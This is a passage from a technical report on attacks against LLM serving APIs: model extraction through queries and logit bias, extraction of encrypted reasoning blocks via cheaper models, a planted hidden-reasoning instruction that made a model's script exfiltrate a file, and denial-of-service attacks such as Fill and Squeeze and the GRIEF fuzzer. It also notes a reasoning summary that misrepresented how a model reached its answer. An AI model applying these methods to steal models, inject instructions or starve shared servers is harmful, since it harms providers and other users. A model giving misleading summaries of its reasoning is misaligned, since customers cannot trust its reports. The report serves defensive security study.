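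Ray Serve guarantees that its job queue delivers each job at least once, so a worker may receive a job that another worker has already finished. In Agarwal's sample, the worker saves the result before marking the job as done. If it crashes between these steps, the next worker repeats the job and saves the result again, which wastes some computation but does no other harm. The same approach would be unsafe for a job that charges a card or sends an email.

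Clients can create duplicates too. Google warns that sending the same batch creation request twice creates two batches. This can easily happen when a connection drops before the reply arrives, because the client has no confirmation that the batch was created. A client can give each batch a distinctive name and check the list of recent batches for that name before retrying.

Automatic redelivery is dangerous when a job's input crashes the worker, because the queue keeps passing the job on and a single bad file can disable one server after another. The standard remedy is to limit the number of attempts, then move the job to a dead-letter queue, where it waits for human attention. Ray Serve has this feature. SageMaker, according to Barking Iguana, doesn't retry failed jobs. That avoids repeated crashes, but the client has to decide which jobs to resubmit, even after temporary faults.

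When a worker runs many jobs at once, a crash interrupts all of them, so the faulty job is harder to find. An operator that counts the crash against every job may discard good ones. Retrying the interrupted jobs one at a time on a separate worker takes longer but identifies the faulty one. The dead-letter queue also holds customers' data, and operators can easily forget it when setting permissions and deletion dates.

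### Jobs submitted with a revoked key

When a customer revokes a stolen key, the gateway refuses new requests that use it. Jobs already in the queue passed the credential check earlier, so they may still run unless the operator intervenes. A thief who submits 100,000 requests with 1,000-token answers in a single call, at a batch price of $10 per million output tokens, commits the owner to about $1,000 in charges. Anthropic caps how many batch requests can wait at once, which limits the damage to some extent.

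How the operator should handle waiting jobs depends on why the customer revoked the key that submitted them. In a routine replacement, cancelling the jobs would only destroy legitimate work. After a theft, the operator should hold or cancel them and stop any callbacks to addresses that the thief supplied. The operator therefore has to record which key submitted each job and ask the customer why they revoked it. It also has to tie ownership of the results to the account instead of the key, or a routine replacement would lock customers out of their finished work.

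### Content checks before and after release

Many services use a second model to screen each answer for harmful content. The type of call affects how much of the answer this model can screen before the user sees it. With an asynchronous job, the operator can check the complete answer before releasing it. This is also possible with an ordinary synchronous call, but the check makes the user wait longer.

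Streaming makes harmful output harder to filter because the user reads the beginning of the answer before the model has written the end. The operator can check each short stretch of text before releasing it, but this slows the stream, and the filter may still miss content that is only recognisable as harmful once later text arrives.

As of 2025, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service held back streamed text by default until its filter had checked it. Customers could instead select an "asynchronous filter", which sent text to the user immediately and checked it in parallel. ("Asynchronous" describes the filter; the call was still a streaming call.) The text arrived more smoothly, but users could see some harmful content before the filter detected it. An application can remove such text from the screen, but the user may already have read it. The filter's delay is more serious if a program acts on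 the text as it arrives, for example by running a command.

An asynchronous job makes a full check possible but doesn't guarantee one. SageMaker puts each result in the storage bucket as soon as the model finishes, so a user who can read the bucket gets the answer whether or not anyone has checked it. To prevent this, the operator can have the model write to a private location and copy the answer to a readable one after the check. Streaming an OpenAI background job also removes the chance to check the full answer before release, because the client receives the text as the model produces it.

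### Risks by call type

| Call type | Risks it removes or reduces | Risks it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous call | No need for a job identifier, a stored result or a callback; the operator can check the full answer before release | Timeouts on long answers; retries that prolong an overload; lost answers when the connection drops |
| Streaming call | Fewer timeouts from idle connections | Release of text before a full content check; errors after the server has reported success; leaks through the size and timing of packets |
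| Asynchronous job | Answers survive a dropped connection; the queue absorbs bursts; the operator can check the full answer before release | Access to other customers' jobs; exposed storage; forged or replayed callbacks; requests to internal addresses; duplicate work; jobs that crash one worker after another; jobs that outlive a revoked key |
| Batch job | As for an asynchronous job, with more freedom to delay work when the service is busy | As for an asynchronous job, plus late error messages, answers matched to the wrong requests, expiry of many requests at once and a large bill from one call |

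## Experiments in copying a model through its API

A client that collects enough of a model's answers through an API can sometimes rebuild the model or part of it. The number of queries needed depends on the kind of model and on how much detail the API returns. In published experiments, it has ranged from a few dozen to tens of millions.

### Solving for a small model's parameters

By 2016, Amazon, Google, BigML and other companies were letting customers train small models on their own data and query them over the internet. Google and BigML also let a model's owner charge other customers for each query. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that a paying customer could often copy the model and stop paying for queries.

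The simplest case is logistic regression, a common method for yes-or-no questions such as whether a payment is fraudulent. The model multiplies each input x by a weight w, adds the results and a constant b, and turns the total z into a probability p:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

An API that returns p also gives away z, because anyone can reverse the second formula:

z = ln(p / (1 − p))

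Because the client chose the inputs, each answer gives a linear equation whose only unknowns are the model's weights and constant. A model with d inputs has d weights and one constant, so finding them takes d + 1 linearly independent equations. With fewer, many different models would fit the answers.

Suppose a fraud model has two inputs, the size of a payment in thousands of dollars (x₁) and the age of the account in years (x₂). The client needs three answers:

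| Inputs (x₁, x₂) | Probability returned | z | What the client learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.2689 | −1 | b = −1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.8808 | 2 | w₁ + b = 2, so w₁ = 3 |
| (0, 1) | 0.1824 | −1.5 | w₂ + b = −1.5, so w₂ = −0.5 |

The client can now score any payment without the API. For a $1,000 payment from a two-year-old account, z = 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, so the probability of fraud is about 0.73.

Tramèr and colleagues copied logistic regressions trained on public data sets with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. The number of queries doesn't depend on the amount of training data, so a model trained on millions of records can take as few queries to copy as one trained on a thousand. An attacker can also choose all the queries in advance and send them as one batch job.

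The researchers then copied models that they had trained in their own accounts on two commercial services. All four copies matched the originals on every tested input:

| Service | Model | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression that recognises handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Logistic regression that predicts income | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree for credit risk | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
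| BigML | Decision tree for a survey about steak | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

The Amazon attacks cost 7 and 15 cents. The digit model has 64 inputs and ten possible answers, so it has 10 × 65 = 650 parameters, and the researchers used one query per parameter. Copying the income model took more queries because Amazon sorted numeric inputs into ranges before passing them to the model, and the researchers first had to find where each range began.

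A decision tree applies a series of tests to the input instead of a formula. Each input ends at a "leaf" with a fixed answer and confidence score. A precise score often identifies the leaf, so a client can change one feature of the input at a time and see from the score where the tree branches.

Equation solving also worked on a small neural network with 2,225 parameters. With 11,125 queries, or five per parameter, the copy agreed with the original on more than 99.9% of tested inputs. At that rate, copying a model with a billion parameters would take five billion queries, and the equations would be much harder to solve. The method therefore threatens small scoring models, such as those used for fraud and credit, but not a whole language model.

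Copying a model can also let an attacker carry out other attacks with fewer queries to the API. One test targeted a model that recognised 40 people's faces. An earlier attack could reconstruct recognisable faces from such a model's outputs, but needed about 800,000 queries for all 40 people. Tramèr and colleagues made an approximate copy with 41,216 queries and ran the rest of the attack on their own computer, where the provider couldn't see or limit it.

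### Parameters, behaviour and accuracy

In the fraud example, the client recovers the model's parameters and can therefore reproduce everything it does. With larger models, an attacker may recover only some of the parameters or reproduce only some of the behavior, so it matters what "copying" means.

Copying a model's parameters means recovering the numbers inside it. Copying its exact behaviour, which researchers call fidelity, means matching its answer on every input, including its mistakes. Copying its task accuracy only means performing the task about as well as the original.

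An attacker's purpose determines whether a copy should be accurate at its task or match the original, including its mistakes. Suppose a spam filter misses 5% of spam. A copy that catches all of it is more accurate than the original but doesn't help a spammer, who wants to know which messages the original lets through. A competitor selling spam filters would prefer the more accurate copy. The percentages that Tramèr and colleagues report measure agreement with the original, so they are most relevant to the spammer. Distillation (training on another model's answers) usually aims for task accuracy.

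A copy can behave exactly like the original model without having the same parameters. If an engineer reorders the units in a layer of a neural network and moves their weights with them, the network's answers don't change, so no number of queries can reveal which order the provider uses. Even a perfect attack has this limit, which also affected the best-known experiment on commercial language models.

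### How logits reveal a language model's width

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered precise information from much larger models by targeting the last layer. The input to this layer is a list of h numbers that summarises the text so far, where h is the model's hidden width. The layer turns this list into one logit for each token in the vocabulary. A logit is the raw score for a possible next token, before the model converts the scores into probabilities.

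The last layer is a table of weights, W, with one row per token and h columns:

logits = W × hidden state

The model computes its logits by scaling each column of W by one number from the hidden state and adding the columns together. Every list of logits is therefore a mixture of the same h columns, whatever the prompt. The vocabulary is much larger than h, the model's width. For example, the smallest LLaMA model has 32,000 tokens but a width of 4,096, so its lists of 32,000 logits can vary in only 4,096 independent directions.

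A tiny model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of three tokens shows why. The third token's logit is always the sum of the other two. One prompt gives the logits (2, 1, 3) and another gives (1, −1, 0). A third gives (0, 3, 3), which is the first list minus twice the second. Every later list is also a combination of the first two, because all the lists lie on one plane in three-dimensional space. A client that sees only these lists can conclude that the width is 2.

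For a real model, the client collects more than h lists of logits in a table and applies a singular value decomposition, which splits the table into independent directions and gives each one a size, its singular value. With perfect arithmetic, exactly h of these values would be above zero, barring an unlikely coincidence in the weights or prompts. Because computers round numbers, the remaining values are tiny instead of zero, so the client looks for the point where the values suddenly drop.

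Carlini and colleagues tested this on six open models whose widths they knew. Their measurement was within one of the true width for five of them. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they measured 757 instead of 768. They found that the model uses only 757 independent directions, so 757 is its effective width.

### What the attack recovered from OpenAI's models

Commercial APIs didn't return full lists of logits. OpenAI's API gave probabilities for a few of the most likely tokens. It also let customers steer answers with a "logit bias" that raised or lowered the logits of chosen tokens, for example to restrict a model to certain words. Carlini and colleagues used this bias to make other tokens likely enough for the API to report, a few at a time, until they had enough logits for each prompt.

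This takes many queries. For a width of 2,048, the attacker needs more than 2,048 logits for each of more than 2,048 prompts, or over 4 million logits in total. Each query is very short, however, so the attack was cheap. With OpenAI's permission, the researchers tried it on five models:

| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
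| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. For ada and babbage, the researchers also recovered the last layer, with a typical error below 0.0007 per weight. They measured this error after aligning their result with OpenAI's true weights, which an outside attacker couldn't do. The attacker would have only the last layer, W, multiplied by an unknown h × h matrix. The attacker can't identify this matrix from the API's answers, because multiplying W by any invertible matrix and undoing the change in the hidden state leaves every answer the same.

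The attack did not recover the rest of the model. In the smallest LLaMA model, for example, the last layer contains about 2% of the 7 billion parameters. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers, because the calculations there are not linear. They also saw no immediate practical harm from exposing the last layer. However, the model's width gives competitors a clue to its total size, which companies often keep secret. The experiment mainly showed that an ordinary customer could extract exact parameters from a commercial language model for a few dollars.

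The researchers told the affected providers about the attack before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block it or make it more expensive. OpenAI had already blocked a cheaper method in 2023, when it stopped returning probabilities for the tokens in a customer's prompt.

### Encrypted reasoning in the client's hands

Many newer language models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is valuable training data because another model can learn the steps as well as the result. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google therefore show customers a summary at most. The model may still need its earlier reasoning in later calls, and storing it for every conversation costs the provider money. Instead of storing it, all three companies sent the reasoning to the client as an encrypted block, which the client returned with its next request.

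Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) found a serious weakness in this arrangement, which they describe in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (also known as "Stolen Thoughts"). In early July 2026, each provider seemed to encrypt every customer's blocks with a single key, so a client could use a block in a different conversation, from a different account and often with a different model from the same provider.

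The strongest models usually refuse to repeat their hidden reasoning, but cheaper models can be prompted to do so more easily. The researchers gave a cheap model an encrypted block of reasoning from a stronger one and got it to write out the contents, so they didn't have to break the encryption or get past the stronger model's refusals.

| Provider | Models whose blocks the researchers tested | Model that wrote out the reasoning | Which models accepted the blocks |
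|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Any of the others, except that only Fable 5 accepted its own blocks |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna; GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, o4-mini | GPT-5.6 Luna | All three GPT-5.6 models; older models accepted only their own |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Pro, 3.5 Flash, 3 Flash, 3.1 Flash Lite, Robotics 1.6 | Gemini Robotics 1.6 | Any of the others |

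The paper gives no overall success rate. The researchers didn't have the original reasoning, so they compared the length of each transcript with the number of reasoning tokens the provider reported. On 120 programming problems, the two usually matched closely. This is decent evidence that the transcripts were complete, but a paraphrase of the right length would also match. The evidence is weaker for OpenAI's models, because the researchers generated up to 50 transcripts of each block and kept the one whose length matched best. OpenAI's system also blocked some transcripts that repeated a long passage of the original reasoning, so the researchers had to extract those passages in short pieces.

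The attack was cheap enough to use for distillation. The researchers estimated that writing out 10,000 long chains of reasoning with Claude Haiku 4.5 would cost about $720, excluding the cost of producing the blocks.

### Secrets in published conversations

Developers often publish records of their work with AI agents, including the encrypted blocks. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 such records and decoded 315,320 blocks. Another language model searched the decoded blocks for private information and found some in 328 records (4.9%). The records from real users' sessions contained 62 API keys and 33 passwords.

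Some developers had probably tried to remove their secrets before publishing, but they could edit only the visible text, not the encrypted reasoning. Asking the agent to clean up the conversation could make the leak worse, because the model would list the secrets in its reasoning while deciding what to delete. The safe course is to remove every reasoning block before sharing a record and to replace any key the agent may have seen.

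A block from a stranger can also contain a harmful instruction. The researchers planted an instruction in one model's hidden reasoning and gave the block to GPT-5.6 Sol. When they then asked for a script to edit a presentation, the script also uploaded the file to an outside server. Someone who resumes a published session could pick up such an instruction without being able to read it.

### Disclosure and repairs

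Matthew Green, who writes about cryptography, told providers in May 2026 that the blocks worked outside their original conversations. According to Green, the providers didn't acknowledge any security implications. Panfilov and colleagues later reported their full attack to the model providers, Microsoft and Hugging Face. All the model providers acknowledged the report. The attacks then stopped working, and by August 2026 the researchers could no longer reproduce their main results.

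The paper proposes several lasting fixes. The easiest is to tie each block to the customer's account so that nobody else can use it. This stops strangers from reading published blocks, but it doesn't stop customers from extracting the reasoning they paid for. Tying each block to one conversation makes extraction harder, but a strict check would stop customers from branching a conversation, shortening its history or switching to a cheaper model halfway through, all of which they have legitimate reasons to do. Storing the reasoning on the provider's servers means the client never holds the block, but it requires more storage and a more complicated API.

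None of these repairs protects blocks that are already public. For those, the provider has to retire the old encryption key, which also stops customers from resuming saved sessions. Even with perfect encryption, a client could still try to get the model to repeat its earlier reasoning, because the model has to read that reasoning to use it.

### Possible traces of copying in open models

Panfilov and colleagues also looked for signs that other developers had trained on hidden reasoning. For each of 30 problems, they gave Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the first 1% of Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning and let it continue. On 29 of the problems, Kimi K3's visible answer shared more words and short phrases with Claude's than it did without the fragment. Inkling, another open-weight model, showed almost no change.

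The result is suggestive, but it doesn't establish where Kimi K3 learned the style. The model might have learned it from Claude's answers on public websites, for example. Joachim Schaeffer, one of the paper's authors, told The Stack that the behaviour was consistent with distillation but that there was no proof. Evidence about actual copying campaigns has to come from providers' records of who sent which queries.

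### What restricting outputs costs honest customers

Most of these attacks depend on details that an API could withhold. Tramèr and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues examined several such restrictions, and nearly all of them take something useful away from ordinary customers:

| Restriction | Effect on copying | Cost to honest customers |
|---|---|---|
| Return only the chosen answer, without probabilities | Small models take roughly 50 to 100 times as many queries to copy | They can't rank cases or choose their own threshold |
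| Round probabilities to two or three decimal places | Weakens equation solving and defeats some attacks on decision trees | They can't distinguish cases with similar scores |
| Reject inputs with missing values | The largest tree tested took 101,057 queries instead of 29,609 | They have to fill gaps in their data before asking |
| Remove logit bias | Blocks the attack on the last layer in its published form | They lose a way to control a language model's wording |
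| Replace logit bias with a list of banned tokens | Blocks the same attack | They can exclude words but not make them more or less likely |
| Allow logit bias or probabilities, but not both in one request | Makes the same attack about ten times as expensive | Tools that need both stop working |
| Add noise to the logits | Blocks the same attack if there is enough noise | Answers may become less useful |

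Rounding the scores gives limited protection against copying. If the fraud model's three answers are rounded to 0.27, 0.88 and 0.18, the client's copy gives the $1,000 payment a 72% chance of fraud instead of 73%. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect on their equation-solving attack. Rounding to two or three made the copies less accurate, but they were still much better than copies made from labels alone. Rounding also makes the scores less useful for ranking. With two decimal places there are only 101 possible scores, so a bank that scores a million payments can't pick out the riskiest thousand if several thousand tie for the highest score.

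Random noise has a similar problem. If the noise changes each time, a client can repeat a query 100 times and average the answers, which cuts the error tenfold. The provider can prevent this by adding the same noise to the answer whenever an input is repeated, but then an honest customer can't average away the error either.

Carlini and colleagues also describe a decoy that hides a model's width. The provider adds columns to the last layer, with weights too small to affect the answers noticeably, and feeds them random numbers. In their demonstration, GPT-2 Small appeared to have a width of 1,024 instead of 768. The decoy does not prevent distillation.

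Differential privacy limits what a model reveals about any one training record, but it does not necessarily prevent a client from copying the model. Tramèr and colleagues point out that a model that ignores its training data and sets every weight to zero is perfectly private, yet a client could recover those zeros as easily as any other weights.

Limiting the probabilities an API returns does little to prevent distillation of a language model, because a copy can be trained on the text alone. Hiding the model's reasoning gives somewhat more protection, but not complete protection. Panfilov and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers collected only the answers and reasoning summaries of GPT-5.4 mini and trained a second model to invent plausible reasoning that fitted them. A small open model trained on the invented reasoning scored 76.0% on a set of mathematics problems, compared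 with 68.4% when trained on the answers alone.

Hidden reasoning also makes a model harder for honest customers to check. When Claude Opus 4.8 worked on a geometry problem from a mathematics competition, the summary described a step-by-step solution, but the decoded reasoning began by recognising the problem and stating the correct answer. A customer who relied on the summary would have been misled about how the model reached its answer.

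Watermarking doesn't change the API's features. The provider slightly shifts the model's choice of words in a secret pattern, hoping that a model trained on the text will pick up the pattern too. This can provide evidence of copying afterwards but doesn't prevent it. A stronger pattern is easier to detect but more likely to affect the quality of the answers.

*Anthropic Says New Claude Defenses Cut AI Reasoning Extraction* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that suspected extraction fell by up to 99% with its new defences. That figure is the best case, and it covers only the attempts Anthropic noticed. A drop that large probably means that the known methods stopped working, but it could also mean that some attackers became harder to detect.

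## Experiments in slowing or corrupting a shared server with valid requests

A client can disrupt a shared service just by keeping the server busy, whereas copying a model requires useful answers from it. Anyone with an account can ask for a long answer. Researchers have studied such requests since 2021, but many experiments measured only how long the hostile request took. The effect on other customers depends on how the server schedules requests and how much memory it has left.

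### From sponge examples to very long answers

The first of these attacks, in 2021, used "sponge examples", inputs designed to make a model use as much time or energy as possible. Some were odd strings of characters that split into far more tokens than ordinary text of the same length. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that sponge examples slowed language models by about 30 times and raised one translation service's response time from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds.

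Later attacks mostly try to make the answer longer. In *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used open models' weights to search for short prompts that make a model unlikely to produce its end token. These prompts pushed the answers of most tested models close to the length cap, so the increase depended heavily on the cap. With a cap of 4,096 tokens, the average answer from a model called Samantha rose from 314 tokens to 3,952, almost 13 times as long. With a cap of 1,024, the average for LLaMA-7B, which already gives long answers to ordinary prompts, rose from 611 to 983. Gu and colleagues point out that the reported strength of such an attack is largely the ratio of the operator's cap to the normal answer length.

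Attackers can create more extra work for a model that reasons before it answers. In one attack in the survey, the attacker planted puzzles in public web content. When an application read the content, its model solved the puzzles, using up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens, and still answered the user's question correctly. The application's owner pays for those tokens, not the attacker.

### Why continuous batching protects other users

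Wang and colleagues tested whether long answers also slow down other users. They ran Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, on vLLM with a 48 GB GPU and a batch size of 16. They replaced part of the traffic with prompts from LoopLLM, an attack that gets a model stuck repeating itself. When these prompts made up 50–75% of requests, other users' time to first token rose by only about 3–5.7%.

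Continuous batching explains most of this. A 10,000-token answer occupies only one of the 16 places, while short requests keep entering and leaving the other 15. A new request may have to wait while the GPU processes the hostile prompt, but it doesn't have to wait for the hostile answer to finish. Wang and colleagues show that the average extra wait is at most:

prefill time of the hostile request / number of places

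If prefill takes 100 milliseconds and there are 16 places, each hostile request adds at most 6.25 milliseconds, however long its answer is.

This bound holds only while the server has free places and memory. If long answers take five minutes each and a new one arrives every 20 seconds, they occupy 15 of the 16 places on average, by Little's law.

Dong and colleagues saw a much larger effect on small servers that they rented from Hugging Face, probably because capacity was short. The servers had one to four GPUs, and a few of the clients were hostile, for example 1 in 10 or 5 in 100. Other users' requests ran as fast as before once they started, but they waited far longer in the queue, and the number of requests completed per minute fell almost to zero.

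The protection was incomplete even in the first test by Wang and colleagues, where other users' answers arrived about 7% more slowly after the first token. The GPU reads the KV cache of every running request at each decode step, so a long conversation slightly slows everyone's answers.

### How many tokens fit on a 48 GB card

Qwen3-8B has the same dimensions as the model in the earlier KV-cache example, so each token takes up 147,456 bytes. Wang and colleagues let vLLM use 90% of the card, or 43.2 GB. The model's 8.2 billion parameters take 16.4 GB at 2 bytes each. The rest can hold:

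(43.2 GB − 16.4 GB) / 147,456 bytes ≈ 182,000 tokens

The real figure is somewhat lower because the engine also needs working memory. The cache has room for about 600 conversations of 300 tokens, but only 18 of 10,000 tokens. If hostile requests of 10,000 tokens each had held three quarters of the 16 places, they would have filled about two thirds of the cache.

Long answers also occupy memory for longer. A 10,000-token answer takes 10,000 steps to write and holds an average of 5,000 tokens in memory, which comes to 50 million token-steps, ignoring the prompt. Ten 1,000-token answers contain as much text but use only 5 million. One 10,000-token answer every ten seconds would use the card's entire capacity, according to Nie and colleagues' capacity formula at 35 milliseconds per step. This would cost the attacker about $5.40 an hour at $1.50 per million output tokens, the price that Wang and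 colleagues assumed.

### What happens when the memory is full

By default, vLLM admits requests in order of arrival. If the first request in the queue needs more memory than is free, the scheduler doesn't check whether a smaller request further back would fit. Every request in the queue then waits for memory, even if the GPU could do more computation.

Meanwhile, the running requests continue to grow. When one needs another block of memory and none is free, vLLM evicts the request it admitted most recently, discards its cache and returns it to the front of the queue. To resume that request, the GPU must reprocess the prompt and all the text generated so far. One extra 16-token block can therefore force the GPU to recompute thousands of tokens. If memory is still nearly full when the request resumes, vLLM may soon have to evict another request.

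Wang and colleagues designed an attack, Fill and Squeeze, that causes both problems. Long requests fill the memory, and shorter ones keep it close to full so that evictions continue. The attacker estimates how full the memory is from the pace of its own streamed answers. The researchers compared this with ExtendAttack, an existing attack that makes a model decode disguised text step by step, which they sent at fixed intervals. Other users' average times to first token were:

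| Model | No attack | ExtendAttack at fixed intervals | Fill and Squeeze with plain-text prompts | Fill and Squeeze with ExtendAttack prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 s | 0.85 s | 11.05 s (75 times normal) | 35.95 s |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.13 s | 10.55 s | 97.83 s (742 times) | 104.50 s |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.08 s | 13.29 s | 5.31 s (68 times) | 16.08 s |

The range of 75 to 742 times in the paper's abstract leaves out the DeepSeek model. Waits also varied widely around the averages, and with plain-text prompts on Qwen3-8B, the slowest 1% of requests waited more than six minutes. After the first token, answers on the three models arrived 2.4 to 5.6 times more slowly than normal. Each Fill and Squeeze test cost the attacker less than a dollar at the assumed prices.

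These results weaken the paper's claim that older long-answer attacks are largely ineffective. On the DeepSeek model, ExtendAttack at fixed intervals did more harm than Fill and Squeeze with plain-text prompts. Long answers did little harm while memory was free, but could do a lot of harm once it ran out.

In a separate test on Qwen3-8B, long requests alone raised the average time to first token to 3.6 seconds, compared with 12.1 seconds for the full attack. Short requests alone had no effect. The rest of the attack therefore depends on the memory being full, which an operator can prevent by stopping any one customer from filling it.

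SGLang can stop admitting requests even earlier, while some memory is still free, because it reserves room for up to 4,096 tokens of each request's future output. Wang and colleagues tried four attacks on Gemma3-12B running on SGLang, three of which did not take the state of the memory into account. All four led to an average time to first token of between 175 and 267 seconds.

### From one test server to a large provider

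The main tests used one GPU and vLLM's default settings, with no memory quotas or prompt filtering. Ordinary traffic consisted of short instructions arriving at random. With longer conversations, the slowdown on Qwen3-8B fell from 75-fold to 41-fold, while the other two models' results changed little. When Wang and colleagues imitated a real service's daily traffic, the attack was up to 40% cheaper at busy times because ordinary users had already filled part of the memory.

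An attack of the same strength failed when the researchers spread the model over eight GPUs. Eight 48 GB cards could hold about 2.2 million tokens of Qwen3-8B's cache, 12 times as many as one card, because they share one copy of the weights. The attack also failed on Llama-3.1-8B, which had a limit of 8,192 tokens in these tests and tended to end its answers early.

A large provider runs many copies of a model and spreads requests among them. If there were 100 copies like the single-card server, filling them all would take 36,000 long requests an hour and cost about $540. A provider could easily notice that many requests from one account, but less easily if they came from thousands of accounts. Large providers may also use schedulers and limits that outsiders can't see.

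Wang and colleagues took measurements with an industry partner on a production service that ran two copies of a model with 235 billion parameters. They tested only whether they could still infer how full the memory was from the pace of the answers, and their classifier was right 77% of the time with one copy and 68% with two. They did not attack the service because they feared disrupting it, so it is still unknown how well the attack would work against a large commercial API. A company that runs an open model on one or two GPUs with default settings has more reason to worry, because its server closely resembles the one in the tests.

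### Testing combinations of requests with GRIEF

Zhao and colleagues looked for bugs in these engines that appear only when valid requests overlap in particular ways, as distinct from known limits such as running out of memory. They built a fuzzer called GRIEF. A fuzzer searches for bugs by generating test inputs, keeping those that cause unusual behaviour and changing them further. GRIEF changes a timed sequence of requests from several clients, whereas most fuzzers change the contents of a single file or message.

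Each sequence records when clients send requests, cancel them or disconnect. GRIEF can change the timing of these events, add or delete them, or join parts of two sequences. For example, it might join a burst of requests from one sequence to the part of another that fills the cache. It monitors response times, memory use and changes in the KV cache to decide which sequences to develop further.

A corrupted answer is hard to distinguish from normal variation. Even if the engine always picks the most likely token, running a request alongside different other requests can slightly change how numbers are rounded. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this rounding difference can change which one the engine picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

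GRIEF replays each suspicious sequence under controlled conditions and finds the first token that differs. For example, the original answer might have "63" where the replay has "87". If the replay gave "87" a probability of 0.41 and "63" a probability of 0.40, rounding could explain the difference. If the probabilities were 0.98 and 0.0001, rounding almost certainly couldn't, and GRIEF would treat the difference as a fault. This test avoids many false alarms, but it will miss a real fault that only changes the choice between two tokens with similar probabilities.

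The researchers ran GRIEF for eight hours on each engine, using a very small model so that tests would run quickly. Their table lists these findings:

| Type of failure | vLLM | SGLang | Total | Confirmed by developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted data or failed separation between requests | 5 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Severe slowdowns | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Crashes or freezes | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The table adds up to 13, but the abstract gives 15. Both say developers confirmed 10, which is the safer figure to use.

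### Wrong answers caused by another request

The most worrying fault made an engine reuse outdated KV-cache data from another request. To see how this affected answers, Zhao and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B school mathematics problems with known solutions. They ran each problem alone, alongside an ordinary request, and alongside a request that triggered the fault, with ten trials of each.

In one problem, a mother receives 24 baby outfits from a friend, twice as many at a party and another 15 from her own mother. The model correctly answered 87 when it ran alone. With the fault, it answered 63 in all ten trials because it left out the first 24 outfits. The answer was still fluent and in the right format, and the server reported no error.

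In another, less clear-cut example, the model correctly worked out that some chickens needed 20 more cups of feed, but then kept checking its work until its response was cut off. The scoring program took the last number in the text, 40, as the answer, although the model had never concluded that. A customer would still have received a poor response.

The attacker apparently couldn't control the wrong answer's content. When the researchers replaced the triggering text with unrelated text, each corrupted answer stayed exactly the same. This suggests that the fault disturbed the calculation without copying the attacker's text into the answer. However, the paper describes one symptom as a value copied from another request, which is hard to reconcile with this finding.

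The examples show that the fault can change answers, but not how often ordinary traffic would trigger it. The fault is listed as CVE-2026-7141 in a public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, which operators can use to check whether their version is affected.

### Starvation by one client

In another test, eight ordinary clients shared a vLLM server on an H100, a fast data-centre GPU. They completed 3,618 requests in the baseline phase, with a median time to first token of 12.1 milliseconds. A ninth client then repeatedly sent one type of valid request, one at a time. Over the next 47 minutes, only 16 of the other clients' requests received a first token, after a median wait of 18.8 seconds. When the ninth client stopped, response times returned to normal.

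Zhao and colleagues traced the problem to extra work on the server's CPU, not to an overloaded GPU. The operating system kept pausing the process that schedules work for the GPU, and the GPU sat idle during those pauses. A better queueing rule inside the engine couldn't have fixed this, because the engine wasn't running for much of the time.

Zhao and colleagues argue that using a fast GPU with a small model makes the result more convincing, since the server had plenty of spare capacity. That is reasonable, but this setup may also exaggerate the effect. A model with 0.5 billion parameters needs very little GPU time per token, so the CPU does an unusually large share of the work. A larger model might be less affected by the same request.

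### A crash that comes after normal answers

The third example involves LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that customise a shared model. A server can keep one large model in memory and use different adapters for different customers. GRIEF found that a particular combination of valid requests, with and without adapters, made SGLang's scheduler lose track of which adapters were loaded. A built-in check then detected an impossible state and shut down the server process.

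GRIEF found this fault in about two minutes. Replaying the sequence crashed a new server in about ten seconds, although SGLang handled each kind of request without trouble on its own. (Some servers also crash when a single malformed request reaches them, which is a different kind of flaw.)

The crash is hard to diagnose because the server keeps answering other requests for a short time after the damage. Its logs show normal activity just before the failure, so an engineer who checks only the last request will probably blame the wrong one. If the server logged each request's arrival time, prompt length and adapter, and whether the client cancelled it, the engineer could replay the sequence without stored prompts.

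### Limits on tokens and memory

Limits on requests per minute don't account for how much work each request needs. *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2024) points out that these limits can also reject customers' requests when the server is idle.

A limit on tokens more closely reflects the actual computation used. The simplest version caps the length of each answer, which also limits the number of decode steps. Gu and colleagues distinguish a cap that the engine enforces from an instruction to the model to be brief, which a client may be able to remove or override. However, a cap also cuts off legitimate long answers, such as the solution to a difficult problem.

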